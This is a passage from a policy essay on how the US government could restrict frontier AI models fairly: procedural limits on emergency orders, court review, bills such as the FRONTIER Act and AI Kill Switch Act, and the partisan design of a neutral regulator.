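Requiring an agency to explain why it treats companies differently addresses bias most directly, and American courts have imposed this requirement before. In the early 1960s the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a small Florida radio station's licence because the station's owners had helped to rig television quiz shows, but it renewed the licences of NBC, which had broadcast rigged shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit told the commission to explain why the differences between the two mattered under the statute. Under a similar duty for AI, officials who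 restricted one lab's model would have to run the same test on comparable models from other labs, or explain why they didn't. The testing could take several days, so the explanation should be due shortly after an emergency order rather than before it.

The duty should also cover favours. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models before an election, while leaving out the Democratic National Committee. If the framework were unpublished, outsiders would not know about the favour.

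Automatic expiry stops a temporary restriction from lasting through neglect, or because officials find it useful as a bargaining chip. But officials have to repeat some work to renew an order, and a dangerous model could return to the market if they miss the date. An expiry date also achieves little if renewal is easy. Presidential emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

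Notifying Congress takes no time. Members of Congress don't need security clearances to see classified evidence, so they can ask for it and hold hearings, which they are more likely to do when the president's opponents run the committees. Democrats will control both houses from January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an order only by passing legislation, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

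The right to appeal to a court makes the other limits on the agency enforceable. Appeals do not delay the government if its order takes effect at once and a judge reviews it afterwards, although the lab loses money while it waits for a ruling.

### How courts review these decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act tells judges to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ...". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

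A judge applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test asks whether the agency considered what Congress told it to consider, looked at the important parts of the problem, and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. She doesn't ask whether she would have made the same decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), she must judge the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend the decision with better reasons they think of later. Judge Lin found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic arbitrary and capricious as well as unconstitutional, according to an August report in Techdirt, a technology blog that sides firmly with the company.

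Judges are most reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions and judgments about national security, and a decision about a frontier model usually involves both. But they sometimes find the evidence too weak. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Two months later a federal judge in Washington suspended the listing, which the Pentagon had based mainly on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025, although the judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons.

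A judge can understand an award without expert help, but she would find it harder to tell whether a technique would let criminals into a hospital's network. Congress could help by requiring the government to file its test results and by paying for an expert who works for the court.

The Constitution requires some fair procedure even where a statute bars courts from reviewing a decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign purchases for security risks. Its statute barred courts from reviewing President Obama's order that Ralls sell its wind farms near a navy site. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure, and that Ralls was entitled to notice and to the unclassified evidence, though the classified evidence could stay secret. The victory was limited because no court could decide whether the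 wind farms threatened the navy, and Ralls settled with the government the next year.

A lab whose model is already on sale could probably rely on *Ralls*, since it owns the model and has contracts with customers. A lab waiting for permission to launch would have a weaker claim. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), due process protects a benefit only if the law entitles someone to it, and nobody is entitled to a permit that officials may refuse for any reason. A published standard would therefore not only tell the lab what to do but also support a constitutional right to a hearing if officials refused a model that met the standard.

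Congress should also specify what happens when officials skip a step. In September the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice as harmless. A statute could instead end an order automatically if the lab doesn't receive the unclassified evidence within, say, 24 hours.

### When a licence restricts speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of laws that require permission before publishing. They haven't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as publishing. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required an export licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear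 the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

Nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model the way programmers read source code. But the model's answers are text that people use to learn and to argue. A lab's free-speech defence would be strongest against an order about what a model writes on politics. It would be weaker against an order about hacking, because courts usually allow rules about what software does if they don't restrict much more speech than necessary.

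If the First Amendment does apply, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what safeguards a licensing law would need. Maryland required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval for every film, and Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without getting approval. The Court held that a board that wants to ban a film has to go to court and prove its case. Any ban before the ruling can last only a short, fixed time, and the court has to rule promptly.

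The wording of a licensing rule matters as well as its timetable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks almost at will. It worried that a newspaper might soften its coverage to stay in the mayor's favour. An AI lab that needs an official's consent every few months has the same reason to avoid criticising that official.

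### What companies, think tanks and legislators propose

Two days before the Fable directive, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government the power to block models and to set limits on that power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, whose makers have to pass technical tests. He would let the government block models only over the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

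The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay lists several such measures for legislators to choose from. An agency might have to sue to get a model withdrawn, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and could not help or harm a developer on unrelated grounds. This is the clearest neutrality rule in any of these proposals, though Anthropic has a lot to gain from it.

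Restricting the agency to listed violations goes too far. Amazon's researchers found the loophole in Fable 5, and the directive came three days after the model's release. If no evaluator had yet reported the danger, an agency under this restriction would have had to wait for one to confirm it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a wider law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A fixed wait treats every lab alike, but an official would have to decide which models are much stronger. Customers and journalists cannot see the work she would be judging inside a lab, so published tests matter even more here than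 they do for releases.

OpenAI's June blueprint would give officials less power to misuse. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block a release. The lab would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could launch without penalty, so officials couldn't stop a model by delaying the test. Khan objects that the testing requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using models without a recognised evaluation, so a lab could still lose its government customers if the test were late.

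Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give officials more power but let them use it alone only briefly. Under ARI's proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, only senior officials named in the statute could issue an emergency order. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse if the court hadn't ruled within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the judge would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, that means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is a fairly low standard.

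The blueprint lists five areas of risk for routine standards, and the regulator could add areas but not remove any. Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations, is the area closest to political speech and so the easiest to abuse. The emergency power isn't confined to the list, because it is meant for dangers that the standards missed. This seems a sensible answer to the main weakness of a closed list, since an official who acts outside it has only three days before a judge gets involved.

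ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force a review, but if Congress didn't renew the scheme, the limits would expire along with the powers, and officials would go back to using export controls and telephone calls.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, a broader package the two had released in draft in June.

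The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes emergency orders that would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive every order. The lab could ask for a quick hearing within the executive branch, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

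Those are real limits, but a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, longer than the few months a lab has to recover the cost of a model. The bill also leaves it to the lab to start the challenge, whereas *Freedman* put that burden on the government.

Another problem is that the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may not require imminent harm. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or violent crime, or a similar listed event. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away.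 A court might read "imminent" to require more, but it would be safer for Congress to require imminent harm, as ARI does.

The bill excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. Anthropic's main argument in June, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, therefore wouldn't fit the exclusion. This exception is reasonable for safety, since otherwise every lab could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. But it increases the need for a separate duty to explain different treatment, which Trahan's summary doesn't include.

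Other clauses would protect labs from targeting in a less obvious way. The act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. A president therefore couldn't lower it to cover a small lab that had annoyed him, though officials also couldn't lower it to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

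| Proposal | Who could stop a model | For what | When an order would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency, perhaps only by suing | Four listed risks | After a set period, for a temporary order that no court has upheld |
| OpenAI | Nobody at CAISI | – | – |
| ARI | Senior officials named in the statute | Severe harm, present or imminent | After 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
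| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order |

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies. All three officials serve at the president's pleasure, so consulting the other two adds more expertise than independence. The off switch would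 be useful under any of these plans, because a lab can't immediately obey a shutdown order without a way to carry it out.

In September, senators were drafting their own bill, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). How much discretion the government would have depends mostly on how the final text defines "unsafe".

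### An order on a Friday evening

Suppose a rival company reports on a Friday afternoon that a simple trick makes Lab A's new model help people break into hospital computers. The commerce secretary wants the model off the market that evening. The table compares what might happen under practice like that of June 2026 and under a procedure that combines several of the limits above. The hours and deadlines are illustrative.

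| Time | 2026 practice | Bound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | A letter cites national security and takes effect at once | The order takes effect at once, names the listed risk and the evidence, and states what repair would end it. Congress gets a copy |
| Saturday | Lab A telephones officials to find out what is wrong | Lab A receives the unclassified evidence, and its cleared staff see the trick |
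| Sunday | Talks begin without an agenda | Government testers try the trick on other labs' models |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | Customers start moving to rivals | The government asks a judge to extend the order and explains any difference in treatment, or the order lapses |
| Wednesday | Lab A wonders whether suing would annoy the officials it is negotiating with | The judge hears both sides and reads the classified evidence in private |
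| Day 7 | Lab A offers a repair without knowing whether it will be enough | The judge rules, and may extend the order by up to 30 days |
| Day 10 | Officials are considering the repair | Lab A submits its repair, and testers have 48 hours to check it |
| Day 12 | No change | The order ends if the repair works |
| Day 18 | The secretary lifts the order, or keeps it | – |

The model goes offline on Friday evening in both columns. If the secretary needs two extra hours to write a proper order, attackers have two more hours, which could matter but rarely would. Testers and lawyers do most of the extra work over the weekend.

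If a delay costs Lab A $1 billion a month, an 18-day delay costs it about $600 million. If the order was a mistake and the judge ends it on day 7, the lab still loses about $230 million. If the trick works just as well on a rival's model, the officials will know by Monday, when they will have to restrict the rival too or justify treating the two labs differently.

The bound procedure carries one serious danger that the 2026 practice doesn't. A dangerous model could return because the government missed Monday's deadline or the judge misunderstood the evidence. Ordinary liability law reduces this risk, because victims could sue Lab A for recklessly restoring a model that it knew could help attack hospitals. Amodei argued in November that AI regulation shouldn't weaken such lawsuits, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing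 the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees, although he is otherwise quite critical of Anthropic.

### Paper compliance and other powers

The main objection to these limits is that a determined president can follow the procedure and still do what he wanted. In January 2017 Trump barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and courts blocked the order. Officials then reviewed how well countries shared information about travellers, and Trump based a new version on the results. The Supreme Court upheld that version by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), even though he had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country. An official who disliked an AI lab could similarly run ten tests on its model, choose the one it fails and write a careful memorandum based on that result.

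But the immigration statute in that case let the president exclude anyone whose entry he considered harmful to the country. An AI law with a closed list and a test published in advance would leave much less discretion. A written record can also expose a false reason. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask about citizenship, supposedly to help enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question long before and had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called his explanation "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. The administration ran out of time to print the forms and dropped the question.

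Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, which helps an official whose paperwork is in order. But *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the conduct since January 2025 that has led judges to stop giving the administration the benefit of the doubt. Such skepticism isn't a dependable safeguard, because another judge may be more trusting.

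A president could also avoid the procedure by using a different power. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress used the same phrase in 1978, when it required court approval for wiretaps in national security cases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without that approval, and the public didn't find out until 2005. His lawyers argued that both the Constitution and a later law on the use of military force allowed him to do so.

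The clause in the FRONTIER Act has a more basic gap: it covers only restrictions that officials justify by citing an imminent catastrophe. If the Commerce Department cited a lesser danger, it could presumably still send an export control letter with none of the act's safeguards, so officials would have more freedom when the threat was smaller. The Center for American Progress proposes a better rule, which would require disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override whenever the executive restricts a model, whichever legal authority it uses.

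Even under that rule, the president could cancel a lab's contracts, hold up its security clearances or have it investigated. Congress can't put all of these actions under one procedure, because the government has to be able to choose its suppliers and investigate crimes. A lab would have to prove retaliation in court, as Anthropic did in California and failed to do in Washington.

Governments often favour a company by not acting against it, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general enforce its reporting and verification rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though they couldn't take a model off the market. The bill would also stop states from adding their own safety reporting or auditing requirements, so a state that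 thought the federal government was protecting a lab could enforce the federal rules but couldn't write stricter ones.

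## Building a neutral body when the parties distrust each other

Congress would have to pass a law to create a neutral body for AI or to bind the Commerce Department, and the law would have to work under presidents of both parties. Polarisation makes such a law more valuable, because a lab would have little to fear from an election if both parties treated AI companies in much the same way. When each party expects the other to use the government against its enemies, a body that both trust protects whichever party is out of power. But the same suspicion makes the body harder to create, because each party checks every clause on appointments, votes and money for an advantage to the other.

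### Agencies designed by people who fear losing

The political scientist Terry Moe gave the best-known account of this problem in his 1989 essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". In his account, the people who win the fight to create an agency know they may lose a later election. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Moe's warning that a winning group can design an agency but "does not own what it creates".

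The winners therefore protect the agency from their successors by writing detailed rules into the statute, relying on professional staff and giving the courts a large role. These measures also restrict the agency's friends. If an AI statute fixed every test, a hostile president couldn't change the tests, but a friendly one couldn't update them either.

The losers help to design the agency too, because the winners usually need some of their votes. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of reading notes on the essay, opponents ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay, and for ways to let politicians interfere. Moe thought these opponents were "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy". One of his examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Unions wanted a strong agency, but business won concessions on its structure, and Congress gave research to a separate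 institute and employers' appeals to a separate commission.

Moe's account poses a problem for anyone who wants fair procedures for AI labs, because a senator who wants careful decisions and one who wants no decisions may propose the same right of appeal. The two would probably differ on deadlines and funding. The senator who wants careful decisions would accept a ten-day limit on appeals and fund enough staff to meet it.

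### When rivals leave each other's agencies alone

Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist at Berkeley, objected that Moe had drawn his main examples of uncertainty from environmentalists and consumer groups, who rarely held power. Such groups have good reason to protect an agency, whatever they must give up to do so. Parties may behave differently if they expect to govern often.

In de Figueiredo's model, parties A and B compete in an endless series of elections. The winner enacts its own programme and either abolishes its rival's or leaves it alone. A party gets 1 in each period when only its own programme exists, 0 when only its rival's does, and β when both do. Each party cooperates until its rival abolishes a programme, and then retaliates for ever.

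Suppose A wins each election with probability γ and values the next period at δ times the present one. Cooperating for ever is worth β/(1 − δ). Abolishing B's programme is worth 1 now and an average of γ in every later period, or 1 + δγ/(1 − δ) in total. A therefore cooperates if:

β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ)

If δ is 0.9 and A expects to win half of all elections, it needs β to be at least 0.55. If A expects to win nine in ten, it needs β to be at least 0.91, because it has little reason to fear retaliation. Close competition therefore makes cooperation easier, contrary to what most scholars had assumed.

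Polarisation has two opposing effects in this model. It lowers the β that A needs, to about 0.33 at even odds if a hostile government does a party harm worth 0.5 in each period out of power. It also lowers β itself, because polarised parties get less from any compromise. We can't determine from the theory which effect is larger.

In a second version of the model, a party can protect its programme permanently, but doing so makes the programme work less well. In a simplified example, an unprotected programme is worth 100 a year to a party while that party governs and nothing while it doesn't. A protected programme survives every election, but red tape reduces its value to 60 or 40.

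| Value with protection | Even odds | One party wins 80 per cent of elections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Both parties protect | Only the weaker party protects |
| 40 | Neither protects | Only the weaker party protects |

At even odds, each party expects 50 without protection, so it accepts protection that yields 60 but not protection that yields 40. At odds of 80 to 20, the stronger party expects 80 and the weaker one 20, so only the weaker party accepts protection at either level. Uncertainty therefore makes it more likely that both parties protect their programmes, as Moe expected, but also more likely that neither does. In the version published the next year, de Figueiredo (2002) concluded that where many institutions can block a law, as in the United States, only electorally weak groups will protect their policies.

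He also described a case with hardly any opposition. By 1926, court rulings had left Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover unable to refuse radio licences, and stations were interfering with each other's broadcasts. Hoover said that "the whole industry and country is earnestly praying for more regulation". In 1927 Congress created a radio commission with wide discretion to serve the public interest, an arrangement that also suited established broadcasters. Frontier labs have asked for regulation too, but they have organised opponents, so Congress is unlikely to give an AI regulator as much discretion.

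Moe's account fits best when the winners have a brief chance to legislate and need their opponents' votes. Cooperation is more likely when both parties expect to govern regularly and gain from stable policy. The United States meets some of the conditions for each. The White House has changed parties at each of the last three elections, so each party has reason to worry about what the other could do with power over AI. But Democrats can't pass a law without Republican help. The evidence for either theory is limited, partly because, as *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with state legislators, points out, political scientists disagree about how to measure uncertainty and insulation.

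### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, according to Political Wire's *Schumer Eyes Flurry of Bills Right Away* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which in the Senate means 67 votes, including 11 Republicans.

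Stanton reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Democrats pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans who saw the election results may cooperate. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, an option that Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, mentions in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Mills also thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president.

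Democrats disagree about who should oversee AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police the companies. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership, wants compulsory independent evaluations and a bipartisan joint committee of Congress (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wants to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies can't stall a bill indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Representative Lori Trahan would keep oversight in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

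Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials would still have discretion under the ban, because someone would have to decide which systems were close enough to superintelligence to count.

Republicans are divided too. In September Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could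 later put into law. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Senator Josh Hawley wants the Energy Department to test advanced models. He is glad that the administration already does some of this informally but wants to "put a little more process around it". In its legislative framework, the White House opposes creating a new federal body to make AI rules and relies on existing agencies instead, an approach the James Madison Institute welcomed. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an advantage in the threat of a veto, since it might push Democrats towards lighter regulation.

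Except for El-Sayed's agency, these plans would mostly leave government decisions with officials the president can dismiss, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that agency's officials too.

### State laws as a bargaining chip

Many Republicans and AI companies want federal law to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a temporary pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, but supporters of a federal override kept trying to pass one. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and it has lost some Democratic support as a result. Senator Maria Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

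Representative Ted Lieu uses the dispute to argue for a deal. Axios reports that he asks the White House and the industry whether they want rules "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* predicts that the different state laws will outlast the midterms but says a federal standard is possible.

Democrats would take a risk by giving up state laws in return for a federal body, because a president could leave the body without members, and neither level of government would then oversee the labs. A law could reduce this risk by suspending state rules only while the federal body has a quorum and enough testers. The industry would then have a reason to press the White House to fill vacancies.

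### Campaign money and the charge of capture

AI companies and their investors have given both parties reasons to suspect a new regulator. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (The Next Web, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation. Anthropic supports Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

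The spending produced few obvious victories. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close general elections also lost. Still, senators who vote on a nominee to an AI commission may have received help from one network or may fear the other.

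Trump's adviser David Sacks says the labs want regulation for their own benefit. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture". In September he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to AI's dangers, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asks why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

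The charge has support on the left. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf points out that Amodei would require other labs to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already uses, so the rules might cost Anthropic less than its rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the conservative magazine National Review found little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals.

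A company can benefit from a good rule, so its interest in a proposal is a reason to examine it closely rather than to reject it. Thomas's point about lost customers answers Sacks's question about slowing down, and Amodei argues that one company's defection could endanger the public. Leaving safety to the labs gives them even more control over it than a captured regulator would. But Sacks is right that a regulator can shut out newcomers, which a lab can't do by writing its own safety policy. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the regulator to show that each rule protects the public and that a smaller company could comply.

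### Where the left and right agree

The left and right agree most on making information public. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led the left-right coalition that asked the White House to publish its testing framework. Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same Washington event on AI in September. Several safety bills have sponsors from both parties, although none had enough support to pass.

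After the Fable directive, Gillian Hadfield wrote that Anthropic and the government had "no neutral way to settle" their dispute. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she proposes private verifiers as a compromise between the right's distrust of government and the left's distrust of markets. She praises a provision in Trahan and Jay Obernolte's earlier bill that would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier finds too dangerous. Because some state attorneys general always belong to the party out of power, a president couldn't protect a favoured lab by doing nothing, and a hostile attorney general would have to persuade a judge before a lab's model could be blocked.

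This agreement is easier to reach because publishing a test doesn't determine who may stop a model. Congress could start with compulsory testing and public standards. But if the body began with only those powers, officials could still use export controls.

### An even split: the Federal Election Commission

Congress created the Federal Election Commission in 1974, after Watergate, to enforce campaign finance law. The commission has six seats. No party may hold more than three, and most actions need four votes, so neither party acting alone can use the commission to punish the other's candidates.

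In practice, a tie usually means that the accused faces no penalty. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated that the share of substantive enforcement votes ending in deadlock rose from about 3 per cent in 2006 to 30 per cent in 2016. Republican colleagues replied that the commission still agreed on most matters. The commission can also do little without four members, which it lacked for most of the 2020 presidential campaign. It lost its quorum again in spring 2025, a few months after Trump dismissed its Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub.

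A commission split evenly between the parties might suit decisions to fine a lab for breaking a rule, since these can wait and the main worry would be partisan abuse. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether to withdraw a model that is helping people attack hospitals, because a tie would leave the model on sale. Secrecy would make this worse, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the commissioners had split over the evidence or over politics. An even split also wouldn't prevent favours to a lab with friends in both parties, and both AI campaign networks have an arm for each party.

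### All or nothing: the base closure commissions

For about a decade before 1988, members of Congress blocked almost every major military base closure to protect jobs at home. Congress then began using independent commissions. Under its 1990 procedure, the Pentagon used published criteria to propose a list of closures, and a commission held hearings and could change the list. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them.

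Nobody could save one base by trading away another, and a member of Congress could vote against the commission's list and blame the commission. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations, and Congress never rejected a list. But in 1995 President Clinton tried to keep jobs at two large air force depots in California and Texas by giving the work to private contractors. Republicans accused him of seeking votes in two big states, and the next round didn't come for ten years. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and Congress repeatedly refused to hold another.

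This procedure could work for general limits on AI risk. A commission could propose one package covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and Congress could accept or reject all of it, so no senator could remove the one limit that troubled a lab in his state. Technical staff would still need to update the tests between packages. The procedure wouldn't work for individual AI models, because there are too few models to make a list, each past review took months, and public hearings would be difficult where the evidence is secret.

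### Delayed start dates

Legislators may find it easier to agree on fair rules if they don't know who will benefit. The Constitution applies this idea to congressional pay by delaying any change until after the next House election. If an AI body were set to open in late January 2029, neither party would yet know which president would appoint the body's members. De Figueiredo found that roughly even odds like these are the most favourable to cooperation. Trump can't run again, so he might also be less inclined to veto a law that mainly restricts his successors.

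Delaying a law's start also gives opponents time to repeal it. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive health insurance plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. A delayed start would not cover urgent decisions in 2027 and 2028 either. It suits permanent arrangements, such as who appoints the members, but Congress would need temporary limits on emergency orders in the meantime.

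### Secrets, salaries and shares

A two-party body can review secret programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism work, has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In 2014 it concluded by three votes to two that the government's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a proper legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the next year. But after Congress made the board independent, it had no members for more than four years. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

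Like a private auditor, an AI body would depend on the executive for security clearances, so a president could weaken it by leaving its staff uncleared. Congress could set a deadline for clearance decisions and require the government to report each refusal to the intelligence committees. The committees would then be able to see a pattern of refusals, though the president could still refuse.

Pay is an easier problem to solve. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, about twice the limit on ordinary civil service salaries. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as lab staff to end up applying to the labs. Congress already lets financial regulators pay more than most agencies can. A hundred AI evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, roughly half what the AI super PACs spent on the midterms.

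Many of the best candidates have worked for a frontier lab, so money won't remove conflicts of interest. Someone who still owns OpenAI shares shouldn't judge OpenAI's models or Anthropic's, since she might gain if the government blocked a competitor. She would have to sell the shares, which can be difficult while the company is private. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make this easier for its former staff. Banning everyone from the labs would exclude too much expertise, so Congress might instead require them to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving a recent employer.

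Candidates from outside the labs have critics too. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that the evaluator METR isn't a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A law guaranteeing access would resolve the second objection.

### The first appointees

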